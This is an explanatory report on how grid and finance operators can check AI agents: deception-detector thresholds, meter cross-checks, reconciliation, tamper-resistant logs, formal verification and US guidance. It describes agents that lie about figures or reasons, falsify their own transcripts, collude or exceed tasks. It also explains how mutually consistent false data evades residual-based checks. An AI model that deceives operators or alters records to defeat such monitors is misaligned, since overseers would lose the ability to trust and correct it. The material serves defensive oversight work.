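Even a 10% overlap removes most of the gain. The company can measure the overlap by running both detectors on 10,000 reports it has good reason to believe are honest. Independent detectors would both flag about one of them. If both flag the same 40, the second detector adds little.

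Shared misses matter more if the company raises an alarm when either detector flags a report. The pair would then miss between 0.25% and 5% of deceptive reports, depending on how much their misses overlap. This rule also produces up to about 200 false alarms a day. Since related models can fail together, a company that wants fewer misses or fewer false alarms should pair detectors that work differently. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes one such pairing, which halts an agent only when both a probe on its activations and a second detector flag the same call. The second detector is either a zero-shot monitor or a trained text classifier.

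### Setting the threshold

An operator sets the false-positive rate by choosing a threshold, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether monitors could predict if an agent that had just read a planted instruction would carry it out. One activation probe had an AUROC of 0.92, yet with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. A strict threshold depends only on the highest-scoring honest cases, and a few very high scores among them can push the threshold above the scores of nearly all the deceptive cases.

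Three other monitors in the same test had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, but they flagged between 18.7 and 20.0% of the safe cases. Gao attributes this to a difference between the cases used to set the threshold and those in the test. The test had slightly fewer unsafe cases than the planned minimum and covered only one small model and one type of attack, so it doesn't show how often probes fail this way.

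The number of honest examples also limits how strict a threshold can be. Suppose the company sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* honest reports. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident only that the false-positive rate is below about 3/*m*. Showing that the rate is below 5% therefore takes about 60 honest reports, below 1% about 300, and below one in 10,000 about 30,000. The grid company writes that many in three days. However, the calculation assumes that the reports are known to be honest and are independent of each other, and three days of reports about the same grid in the same weather are far from independent.

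Coarse scores also limit how low a company can set the false-positive rate. If a language-model monitor scores reports from 0 to 10 and gives 2% of honest reports a 10, the company has to accept a false-positive rate of at least 2% or flag nothing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this limit a saturation floor.

False alarms also add up when a detector scores every step of a task. If an agent takes ten steps to write a report and the detector wrongly flags 1% of steps independently, 9.6% of honest reports, or about 960 a day, would get at least one false flag. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers this share somewhat. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, flagging a nominal 5% of calls would have affected about 69% of episodes if the flags were independent, but the actual figure was 59%. An operator should therefore ask a vendor for the false-alarm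 rate per report.

### How many alarms a control room can handle

Industrial plants have long had standards for alarms. The best known are ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an equipment users' association. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their limits. The target is about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console, about two is sub-optimal, and more than that is poor. The target is based on the ten minutes an operator needs, on average, to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading recover.

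The target for one console is one alarm per ten minutes, or 144 a day, so 100 false alarms a day from a deception detector would take up about 70% of it. Many consoles already exceed the target. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports a study of 37 consoles with a median of 1.77 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation. The detector would add about 0.7, raising the median console to about 2.5, which is in the poor range.

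The problem is worse for high-priority alarms. The standards recommend that only about 5% of alarms have the highest priority, which is roughly seven a day at the target rate. A warning that the reserve figure may be false seems to belong in that group, and the detector would produce a hundred of them. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who receive too many alarms stop believing them and habitually ignore them. These limits come from process industries such as chemicals, and under the guidance other industries should adjust them, but ten minutes of attention per alarm is probably no more than someone needs to work out whether a report is deceptive.

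The false alarms would also cluster when the control room was busiest, such as during a storm. At 10,000 reports a day, the company's systems write about 70 every ten minutes. If a storm made honest reports so unusual that the detector flagged 15% of them, it would raise more than ten alarms in ten minutes, which the standards count as an alarm flood.

It makes more sense to send these alarms to a separate analyst, as banks do with suspected fraud. At ten minutes each, 100 alarms a day would take almost 17 hours to review. Fraud teams typically set the threshold to produce about as many cases as their analysts can review. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes the same approach in research on AI monitoring, where one protocol limited human review to 2% of an agent's runs.

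Allowing fewer false alarms means missing more fraud. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) measures fraud detection for AI agents that spend money. The same detection software caught 26% of the fraud when it could send 1% of honest sessions to review, 44% at either 5% or 10%, and 69% at 20%. The benchmark also has a stricter threshold for blocking a purchase than for flagging it, because refusing an honest customer costs more than a review. A grid company could likewise set a lower threshold for an automatic recheck than for withholding the report from the control room.

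Market-surveillance teams at exchanges and brokers also treat an alarm as the start of an inquiry. Their software flags a pattern, such as large orders that a trader cancels just before they would execute, and an analyst compares it with the exchange's order records before anybody accuses the trader. The analyst can rely on those records because the trader doesn't write them.

Some AI monitors already raise far fewer than 100 alarms per 10,000 records. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from its own tests, and none of the highest severity. That is about seven a day, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. An operator could easily review that many, but the count doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the monitor missed.

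### Checking a report against the meters

The grid company can automate its recheck of a flagged reserve figure. For units that are already running, reserve is the most they could generate minus their current output, which meters record. Suppose an agent reports 480 megawatts of reserve, while the metered figure is 455 megawatts with a typical measurement error (standard deviation, σ) of 5 megawatts. The gap is 25 megawatts, or five standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one in 1.7 million honest reports.

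Grid operators already run a more general version of this check, called state estimation, to find faulty meters. A grid's state *x* is a list of *n* numbers, which give the voltage at each substation and its phase angle, meaning its timing relative to a reference point. The control centre can't observe all of these directly. It has *m* readings *z*, mostly of power flows, and *m* is larger than *n*, so the readings partly duplicate one another. The laws of electricity supply a function *h* that gives the reading each meter would show in state *x* if it had no error. Software then looks for the state that makes

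J(*x*) = Σ(*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*))² / *σᵢ*²

as small as possible. Dividing by *σᵢ*² gives accurate meters more influence over the result.

If the readings contain only ordinary noise, the smallest J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, a standard curve for sums of squared errors. The engineer chooses a false-alarm rate, looks up the threshold that J would exceed at that rate by chance, and treats anything higher as a sign of bad data. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes this as the most widely deployed test of its kind.

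The agent's report can go into the calculation as one more reading. Suppose that it also has a standard deviation of 5, and that there is just one unknown, the true reserve. The best fit to 480 and 455 is their average, 467.5, and

J = (12.5² + 12.5²) / 25 = 12.5.

Two readings and one unknown leave one degree of freedom, for which the threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate is 6.63. The readings therefore conflict, but each is equally far from the average, so the test can't show which is wrong.

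A third source can show which reading is wrong. Suppose the power stations' own meters, read over a separate line, show a reserve of 457 megawatts. The best fit is now 464, the differences are 16, −9 and −7, and J is 15.4, above the threshold of 9.21 for two degrees of freedom. *Modeling and performance evaluation of stealthy false data injection attacks* (2016) describes how control-centre software then removes the reading with the largest difference, adjusted for that meter's accuracy, and estimates the state again, repeating this until the remaining readings agree. Here it removes the agent's 480. The other two average 456, J falls to 0.08, and the control room can plan with 456 megawatts whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

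A check like this works well alongside a lie detector because errors in a power meter have little to do with the wording of a report or the model's activations. If the company runs the check only on reports the detector flags, and the check has a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector's 100 false alarms a day would fall to about one. A report that fails both tests may still be an honest error or a hallucination, which control room staff would also want to know about.

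Measurement noise can hide small falsehoods. If the company compares each report with the metered figure and sets the alarm for a 1% false-alarm rate, any gap below about 13 megawatts passes, so an agent that always overstated reserve by 10 megawatts would pass on most days. Over 30 days, however, random measurement errors mostly cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.9 megawatts, so a steady gap of 10 would be obvious. A badly calibrated meter could also cause that gap, but somebody can test the meter's calibration.

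### False readings that agree with one another

State estimation tests whether readings are consistent, so it can miss false readings that are consistent with each other. Suppose three meters, at the two ends of a short line with negligible losses and at the factory it supplies, each read 100 megawatts with a standard deviation of 2. If an intruder adds 10 to all three readings, they still agree, so J doesn't change and the software reports a flow of 110.

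The same trick works on a whole grid. In a simplified linear model the readings are *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *H* is a table describing the grid and *e* is noise. An intruder who adds *Hc* to the readings, for any list of numbers *c*, produces

*z* + *Hc* = *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*.

The software then finds a state that is wrong by exactly *c*, but the differences between the readings and the fit are unchanged. *Structural-constrained Methods for the Identification of Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) explains that neither the chi-squared test nor the search for the largest difference can detect this. Xiao and Weng show that a similar limit applies to the full, nonlinear equations. They also show that an intruder may not need to know the table *H*, because a neural network built around the general form of those equations can learn enough from past readings. They tested this on simulated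 grids with 14 to 200 nodes.

It therefore matters who can alter the readings. An agent that only writes a report can't make the meters agree with it. But if the company also has the agent fill in missing readings or correct ones that look wrong, the check may end up comparing the agent's report with the agent's own data. This can happen without anyone intending an attack. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a broken unit is running may correct the readings to fit that belief.

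A single meter that the agent cannot reach can expose the problem, but only if staff respond to the alarm correctly. If two of the three meters on the line read 110 and the protected one still reads 100, J is 16.7, above the threshold of 9.21. But the protected meter is furthest from the average, so the standard routine would delete its reading and accept the false value. An engineer should check the meters in person before the software discards any reading. Similarly, CISA and its partners advise operators to train staff to check AI output against alternative sources, such as voltage readings, temperature sensors and their own senses.

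### Reconciliation in a bank

Finance has few physical meters, but most transactions leave records with more than one party. In reconciliation, staff or software compare these records and investigate every difference, which they call a break. Suppose a trading agent reports that the bank holds 52,000 shares of a company at the end of the day. The bank started with 50,000, and the exchange's confirmations show that it bought 12,000 and sold 7,000. It should therefore hold

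50,000 + 12,000 − 7,000 = 55,000.

The agent reported 52,000 shares, 3,000 fewer than the expected 55,000. The bank can check its own record of orders and the statement from the custodian, the separate firm that holds the shares. If both support 55,000, the agent's figure is wrong. If the custodian also shows 52,000, the bank may be waiting for 3,000 shares it has bought but not yet received.

A share count has no measurement noise, so even a difference of one share deserves an explanation. Mismatches between records can still be false alarms because the records update at different times. A bank can remove many of these false alarms by comparing the records again after the trades settle, but it then learns of a real problem a day or more late.

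The bank can also reconcile cash by comparing its ledger with statements from other banks. In each case, at least one record has to come from outside the agent's control. An agent that both places orders and enters them in the ledger can easily keep the two consistent, so the bank needs the exchange's or custodian's copy and should fetch it without the agent's help.

### Logs that the agent cannot write

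Some reports contain claims about what the agent did, such as "I checked the outage notices at five o'clock". No meter records that, but a company can set the outage database to log each query with the time, the account that sent it and the rows it returned. If the log has no query after four o'clock, the claim is false.

The log also helps staff explain a wrong figure. If the database returned the notice for a broken 500-megawatt unit and the agent still counted the unit, staff can rule out stale data. They still have to work out whether the agent overlooked the notice, misunderstood its instructions or deliberately ignored the notice.

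An agent's own record of its work is much weaker evidence, as the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident showed. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga argues that companies should treat an agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim and keep the receiving system's log where the agent can't reach it. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is sound.

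In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published similar US government guidance. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its task, and is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include keeping agents away from monitors and logs, and retaining tamper-resistant, time-stamped records. Investigators should verify key facts with humans and cross-check them with models from a different family. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST has yet to work out how its general guidance on logs should change for AI.

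A common way to make a log tamper-resistant is to have software add a short fingerprint to each entry, computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Editing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so a company that keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint on another machine can detect the edit. This protects entries only after they are written, so it doesn't prevent or detect an agent writing false ones.

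The agent also needs its own account. If it shares a login with the night shift, the log can't show which of them changed a figure. In its guidance, CISA asks for a distinct AI identity in the logs and one-way transfer of data out of the OT network. With one-way transfer, the grid agent at level 4 could read plant data but would have no path back to alter the originals.

Companies often delete logs too soon. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical retention period. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. With 90 days of logs, the Australian authorities would have had six days left to secure the evidence, and the three companies would have had no logs from the day of the breach.

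### True figures and false reasons

None of these checks would have caught the simulated insider trader, which lied only about its reason for the trade. The exchange, the ledger and the custodian would all have confirmed the trade. A message log could have shown that the tip arrived shortly before the order. That would be good grounds for questioning the trader, but it wouldn't prove that the tip was the reason.

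An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. If it reports 455 megawatts correctly but doesn't mention that the largest unit is overheating, the figure passes every comparison. The company can reduce this risk by listing the facts that every report must contain, such as current warnings for each large unit. If the agent then hides a warning by entering "none", staff can check that entry against the plant's own alarm log.

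Forecasts are harder to check, because nobody can measure this evening's reserve in the afternoon. The company can check the inputs straight away, such as which units have outage notices, and if it doubts that a unit would start, it can order the unit to do so. Otherwise it has to wait and compare the forecast with what happened, which is too late to help with that evening's purchase.

A long series of such scores can still show whether the agent's overstatements cluster on days when reserve is expensive. A miscalibrated meter probably wouldn't cause that pattern, since it doesn't respond to prices. But expensive days often have heavy load, which makes some meters less accurate, so the company could compare days with similar loads but different prices. If the pattern remained, the company would have good evidence that the agent's effective objective includes keeping reserve purchases low,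 even without knowing whether the agent had the right figure and withheld it.

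## Proving limits on what a controller can do

None of the methods described so far establishes with certainty what a system is aiming at or whether it has misreported something. If the system controls equipment, its operator can ask the narrower question of whether its output can ever go outside safe limits. A proof that the battery dispatcher can never order a discharge that overloads a line holds whether the dispatcher is pursuing reliability or the vendor's revenue.

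Engineers use formal verification to prove limits on what a controller can do for every input in a stated range, not just the inputs somebody tested. Chip designers have used the technique for decades, but it is newer for neural networks and still works best on small ones.

### Checking a small grid network

Grid operators repeatedly solve a problem called optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand without exceeding the limits of any generator or line. A neural network trained on past solutions can produce an approximate answer much faster than a conventional solver, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the answer stays within those limits.

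Each unit in a typical network of this kind computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs *y* = max(0, *z*). Standard optimisation software can handle the sums but not the max, so the verifier adds a variable *a* that can only be 0 or 1. If *z* always lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z*, *y* ≤ *u*·*a*, *y* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *a*).

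When *a* = 1, the last inequality becomes *y* ≤ *z*, and since *y* ≥ *z* also holds, *y* = *z*. When *a* = 0, *y* ≤ 0 and *y* ≥ 0, so *y* = 0. The software then searches for the input that causes the largest violation of a limit. If that input stays within the limit, so does every other input in the range.

A network with one unit is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a town's demand *d* is between 60 and 100 megawatts, and the network sets a local generator's output *g* as follows:

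*z* = *d* − 80, *y* = max(0, *z*), *g* = 50 + 1.5*y*.

The generator can produce at most 75 megawatts. Here *l* = −20 and *u* = 20, and there are two cases:

- If *a* = 0, then *y* = 0 and *g* = 50, well within the limit.
- If *a* = 1, then *g* = 50 + 1.5(*d* − 80), which is highest at *d* = 100, where it reaches 80.

The worst order is therefore 5 megawatts over the limit. Only demands above 96.7 megawatts break the limit, so a tester whose examples stopped at 95 would have found nothing wrong. If the developer retrains the network and the 1.5 becomes 1.2, the highest possible order is 74 megawatts. Checking the same two cases then proves that the generator stays within its limit at every demand from 60 to 100 megawatts, including demands that were never tested.

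With 150 units there are 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of zeros and ones, or about 10⁴⁵. The software avoids checking most of them by discarding groups that can't contain a case worse than the worst it has already found.

### What the first proofs found

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, applied this method to neural networks with three layers of 50 units. Their test grids had 9 to 300 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect), and each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They compared the worst violation in 100,000 sampled situations with the worst one the solver could find.

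| Test grid | Worst line overload in the samples | Worst line overload found by the solver | Worst generator violation in the samples | Worst generator violation found by the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0 MW | 0 MW | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW |
| 118 buses | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW |
| 300 buses | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was about 33 times what the random samples had shown, or 12% of the grid's maximum demand. The worst inputs lay at the edges of the permitted range, and random samples presumably rarely put many loads at their extremes at once. This suggests training the network on a wider range of loads than it will meet in service. When Venzke and colleagues checked three of the grids on a range 8 percentage points narrower at each end, every worst-case figure fell to less than a fifth of its original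 value.

The whole calculation took about five minutes on a laptop, partly because the researchers fixed more than half of the units as always on or always off. Those units had never switched in the samples, but an input outside the samples might make them switch unless a separate calculation rules that out. The search would miss such an input, so the true worst case could be higher than the table shows.

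### Sizes reached in 2025 and 2026

The 2020 proofs used a simplified version of the grid equations that treats voltage as constant. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) used the full equations for alternating current. It covered grids of 57 to 793 buses and neural networks with three layers of up to 250 units each. The binary encoding is too slow for these problems, so the researchers used bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the neural network layer by layer.

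Bound propagation is fast but can overstate the range of possible outputs. Suppose two units receive the same *z*, between −20 and 20, and feed the output with opposite signs. Their contributions always cancel, but a method that bounds each unit separately may report a possible output of 10 or more. The software can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into smaller parts. If it runs out of time before reaching an answer, it has neither a proof nor a counterexample, and *E-Globe* (2026) notes that many cases end as "unknown" in this way.

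Giraud and colleagues also used the bound as a penalty in training. On the 793-bus grid, this cut the bound on the worst voltage violation from 53 times the normal voltage to 0.35 times. The largest violation in their test set was 0.05 times, so the true worst case is between 0.05 and 0.35. Grids usually keep voltage within about 5 to 10% of normal, so the new bound is still far too high to show that the network is safe. The researchers describe all operational limits as verified, meaning that they computed a bound for each one. On the 57-bus grid, they did prove that no line would ever overload.

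Researchers can still search larger networks for bad cases. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to about 10 million parameters to choose which power lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high. They searched for inputs where the network's choices would cut off the most demand, and always found worse cases than random sampling did. These cases show that a network can do at least that much harm, but they don't rule out more.

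Verification software can also be wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and benchmarks that include power-flow networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. Eight of the tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require the tools to produce proofs, which a second program could check. Proofs also tend to assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an operator should want some margin between the proven worst case and the limit.

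Verification also needs the network's weights, so with a closed product the vendor has to supply them or run the check.

### Backup controllers and protection systems

An operator can limit what a network does without seeing its weights by putting something simpler between the network and the equipment. The simplest option is a clamp, which cuts an order for 80 megawatts to 75. Clamping one generator this way leaves the town in the example 5 megawatts short, so another source has to make up the difference. Giraud and colleagues also point out that an operator cannot directly clamp the voltages and line flows across a grid. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes a more capable version, in which extra "repair" layers turn the network's output into a feasible solution.

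Control engineers often pair a complex controller with a much simpler backup that is small enough to verify. The complex controller runs the equipment in normal conditions, and a monitor switches to the backup when a limit gets close. The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to keep the equipment within the limit. Suppose a battery must always keep 20 megawatt-hours for emergencies and can discharge at no more than 60 megawatts, or one megawatt-hour a minute. If the monitor reads the charge once a minute and the backup needs another minute to stop the discharge, the monitor has to switch once the charge reads 22 megawatt-hours. That threshold depends only on the battery and the timing, so the limit would hold even if the complex controller were trying to break it.

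Grids already have protection that works this way. A protective relay measures the current on a line and opens a breaker if it is too high, whatever the control software has ordered. Other relays disconnect customers when the frequency falls too far. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost two large generators at almost the same time after a lightning strike. The loss exceeded the available reserve, and the relays cut off about a million customers to stop the frequency falling further. If a false report from the grid agent left the control room short of reserve, the same relays could prevent a wider collapse, but many people would still lose power.

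Chemical plants and refineries have safety instrumented systems, with their own sensors, logic and valves. Such a system might shut off the feed to a reactor when the pressure is too high, regardless of what the main controller is doing. The safety system is only useful if it is separate from the main controller. In 2017 attackers got the Triton malware into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. An AI agent with a network connection to such controllers could in principle tamper with them too, so operators shouldn't give an agent that connection.

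In finance, brokers set limits on the size and value of orders, and software rejects any order above them before it reaches the exchange. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, when faulty software sent out large numbers of unintended orders. American stock markets also stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, except late in the session. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. These halts took effect four times in March 2020.

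Limits like these cap what a runaway trading agent can lose, but they would do little to prevent the deceptive and collusive behaviour in the experiments described earlier. A modest order based on an insider tip would fall within a size limit. The colluding algorithms earned their extra profit by trading less aggressively than competing traders would, so a maximum order size wouldn't have stopped them.

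### The dispute over proofs for general AI

David Dalrymple and his co-authors want to extend this kind of guarantee to much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen
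- a verifier, which produces a proof or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification within the world model

The guarantee can also be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The grid proofs already fit this scheme: the power-flow equations are the world model, the line and generator limits are the specification, and the optimisation software is the verifier.

In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, software would struggle to get accurate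 enough data about the starting conditions to prove anything strong.

A poor world model can make a proof worthless even in a narrow field. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) describes how to find inputs for which the neural network predicts a voltage within limits but the physical equations give a voltage outside them. A verifier that relied on the network's prediction would accept these cases as safe.

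Supporters of the proposal reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the detail a model needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, and that developers can deliberately make the model overstate the possible effects. Engineers already verify aircraft controllers without a perfect model of the atmosphere. An operator could also monitor whether the model still matches reality and switch the AI to a safe mode if it doesn't. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one advocate of provable safety accepts most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. The advocate expects that within a decade adversaries will be much more powerful and AI systems will be much better at mathematics.

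One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a co-author's reply, calls it "risible" to claim that useful overestimates of this kind are feasible. The same commenter likes the idea of monitoring, but says a real guarantee would make it unnecessary. Another thinks that most of the plan is immature, but that AI could help secure ordinary software.

Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the task. Engineers know the equations for a power line very well and can state its limit as a number, so a proof about line flows can be useful. For an AI system that writes advice, the world model would have to include the people who read the advice, so Dickson's objection seems decisive for now.

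### Why language models are out of reach today

Part of the obstacle is the structure of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each token a score *s* and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s_j*) / Σ exp(*s_r*), where the sum runs over all the tokens.

Raising one token's attention score lowers the weight of every other token, so a verifier can't bound the tokens one at a time. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. If a verifier knows only a separate range for each score, the worst case always has each score at the top or bottom of its range. For *K* tokens, the verifier needs to check only *K* + 1 combinations.

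The improvement was large on very small models. The task was to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 and prove that small changes to the pixels wouldn't alter the answer. At one level of pixel change, the share of images classified correctly with such a proof rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share was only 1.2%. These models had a single attention block, whereas large language models have dozens.

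The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers had kept them shallow and narrow so that tools could handle them. Llama 3.3 70B has nearly a million times as many parameters. Memory is also a constraint, because the leading method has to fit its matrices on a single chip. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explores ways to spread them across several. Ladner and colleagues cite new work towards verifying large GPT models, so the limit on model size may rise. But as recently as October 2026, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still described formal guarantees for language models as a need, and sought a way to provide them through simpler, well-understood models of computation.

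Software can check an order against a generator's limit because the limit is a number. Nobody has a formula that distinguishes honest reports from deceptive ones, and more computing power wouldn't provide one, because whether a report deceives depends on what the system has worked out and on what the reader will conclude.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that researchers offer other kinds of assurance for large language models. Some certify a filter around the model, some give statistical guarantees over a range of prompts, and some enforce explicit rules on an agent's actions while it works. The rules on actions are the closest equivalent of a protective relay. A grid company could use a small program to reject any attempt by its agent to write to the archive of plant readings, and could verify that program thoroughly, but the model behind the agent would remain unverified.

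### Harm within the limits

A proof doesn't prevent harm that the limits permit. In a shortage, the dispatcher with the protected reserve of 20 megawatt-hours could still sell everything above the handover point to the neighbouring grid. This would earn the vendor money while local customers lost power, and no line or generator would exceed its limit.

The specification can also be wrong. If the rule is that the battery's charge must never fall below 20 megawatt-hours, the backup controller will also block the emergency discharge that the company kept that charge for. A line can carry less power on a hot day, so a proof that used its winter limit may allow an overload in August. A proof also holds only for the range of inputs it covers. Venzke and colleagues left out loads above 100% of the maximum, because the grid often can't meet them without disconnecting customers. Their proofs don't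 cover those shortages, when a hidden objective may be most likely to show. The proofs also assume a fixed grid layout, so they no longer apply if a storm brings down a line.

False advice is even harder to limit, because a person carries it out. If the grid agent reports 1,200 megawatts of spare capacity when there are only 700, the shift engineer buys no reserve, and every order that reaches the equipment is normal. A reader of the co-author's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asks how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology, and there is no good answer yet.

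The company can rely less on the agent's advice for some decisions. Suppose it needs 1,000 megawatts of spare capacity for the evening peak. If it had bought 300 megawatts of reserve every evening, whatever the agent reported, it would have had enough on the day of the false report. But it would have paid for reserve it didn't need on many other evenings, and would still have fallen short whenever the true spare capacity was below 700 megawatts.

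## What operators can demand: access, contracts and rules

A grid company can buy extra reserve on its own, but most ways of checking its AI agent depend on information that other companies hold. The developer has the weights, activations and training records. The vendor usually has the product's standing instructions to the model, the data from any extra training the vendor did, and the logs of the agent's tool calls. The grid company has the agent's outputs and its own meter readings. An outside auditor has only what the others provide.

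### Who can run each method

The table shows who can normally use each method on three kinds of product: a closed model that the developer hosts, an open-weight model on the operator's own machines, and a small controller built for one job, such as a battery dispatcher.

| Method | Access it needs | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model on site | Small controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Inputs and outputs | Operator | Operator | Operator |
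| Checks against meters or ledgers | Outputs and independent records | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Full chain of thought | Developer | Operator | Does not apply |
| Lie-detecting probes | Activations | Developer | Operator | Does not apply |
| Audit with interpretability tools | Activations and weights | Developer, or an auditor it admits | Operator, or any auditor it hires | Rarely worthwhile |
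| Retraining a copy to expose hidden ability | Weights, or a training service | Developer, or an auditor it admits | Operator, or any auditor it hires | Vendor |
| Inspection of rewards and penalties | Training history | Developer, and the vendor for its own additions | Developer, and the vendor for its own additions | Vendor |
| Mathematical proof | Weights and a numerical limit | Not yet possible | Not yet possible | Vendor, or an operator with the weights |

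With a hosted closed model, the operator can run only the first two methods without help. The developer may also replace the model without changing the product's name. A grid company that spent a winter on shadow running would then have results for a model it no longer used, and might not know it.

An open-weight model solves that problem, because the file on the company's machines changes only when the company changes it. The company can also give the file to any auditor without asking the developer. But the company still lacks the training history, because the weights don't record which behaviour the developer rewarded. Access is also of limited use without people who know how to use it, and a small water company would probably have to hire somebody. The AISI auditors could read activations and eventually retrain the models, but they still classified only two of five correctly.

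A purpose-built controller is the easiest of the three to check. Often one vendor wrote the training code, chose the penalty and kept the weights, so the operator negotiates with only one company. An engineer can read the penalty, and a solver can check the limits. Such a controller can't write a capacity report, but the most important number in that report may not require a language model to calculate. An ordinary program can add up the available units, and the language model can write the text around the total. CISA and its partners similarly advise operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before turning to AI.

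### What the 2025 guidance asks of vendors and operators

CISA and its partners want operators' contracts to require vendors to give explicit details of a product's AI features, list its software components and disclose where the models run. The contracts should also let operators control when AI features are on or off, and require vendors to tell customers if they find any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should ask whether the product can work on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

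That last demand is the most useful against deception. If a vendor learned from an audit that its agent overstated capacity on high-price days, it would have to tell the control room. But the clause doesn't require the vendor to look for such a problem.

The agencies recommend testing the AI first on purpose-built infrastructure, then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware attached, and only then in production. Operators should keep validating its performance afterwards and set thresholds at which the site returns to conventional automation. The agencies hold humans responsible for physical safety. They ask operators to list every AI component and whatever relies on it, and to log inputs and outputs. They advise particular caution with AI that acts directly on equipment, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. Operators should also plan how to bypass or replace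 the AI, and include its failures in their existing safety and emergency procedures.

Some of this advice works less well for a system that might mislead. The agencies suggest that staff request documentation of how an AI reached its output. If the system is a language model, it writes that documentation itself and may leave out whatever influenced the answer. The agencies consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial sites.

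The guidance also describes a fictional company that wants to buy AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets requirements for data security, network load and a low rate of false alarms, but its three measures of success all concern performance: a 25% fall in downtime, a 15% fall in maintenance costs and a 10% rise in overall equipment effectiveness. If the vendor also sold spare parts, its model might be biased towards early replacement. A biased model that cut maintenance costs by 16% would meet the cost target, even if an unbiased one would have cut them by 22%. The agencies mention premature replacement as a risk, but they attribute it to poor prediction, and none of the three measures could distinguish a poor predictor from one that favours the vendor.

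### The October 2026 definition of a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) deals more directly with agents that depart from their task. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. An executive order told American agencies to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) These voluntary practices are mainly meant for developers and testers, but they may also apply to companies that deploy agents.

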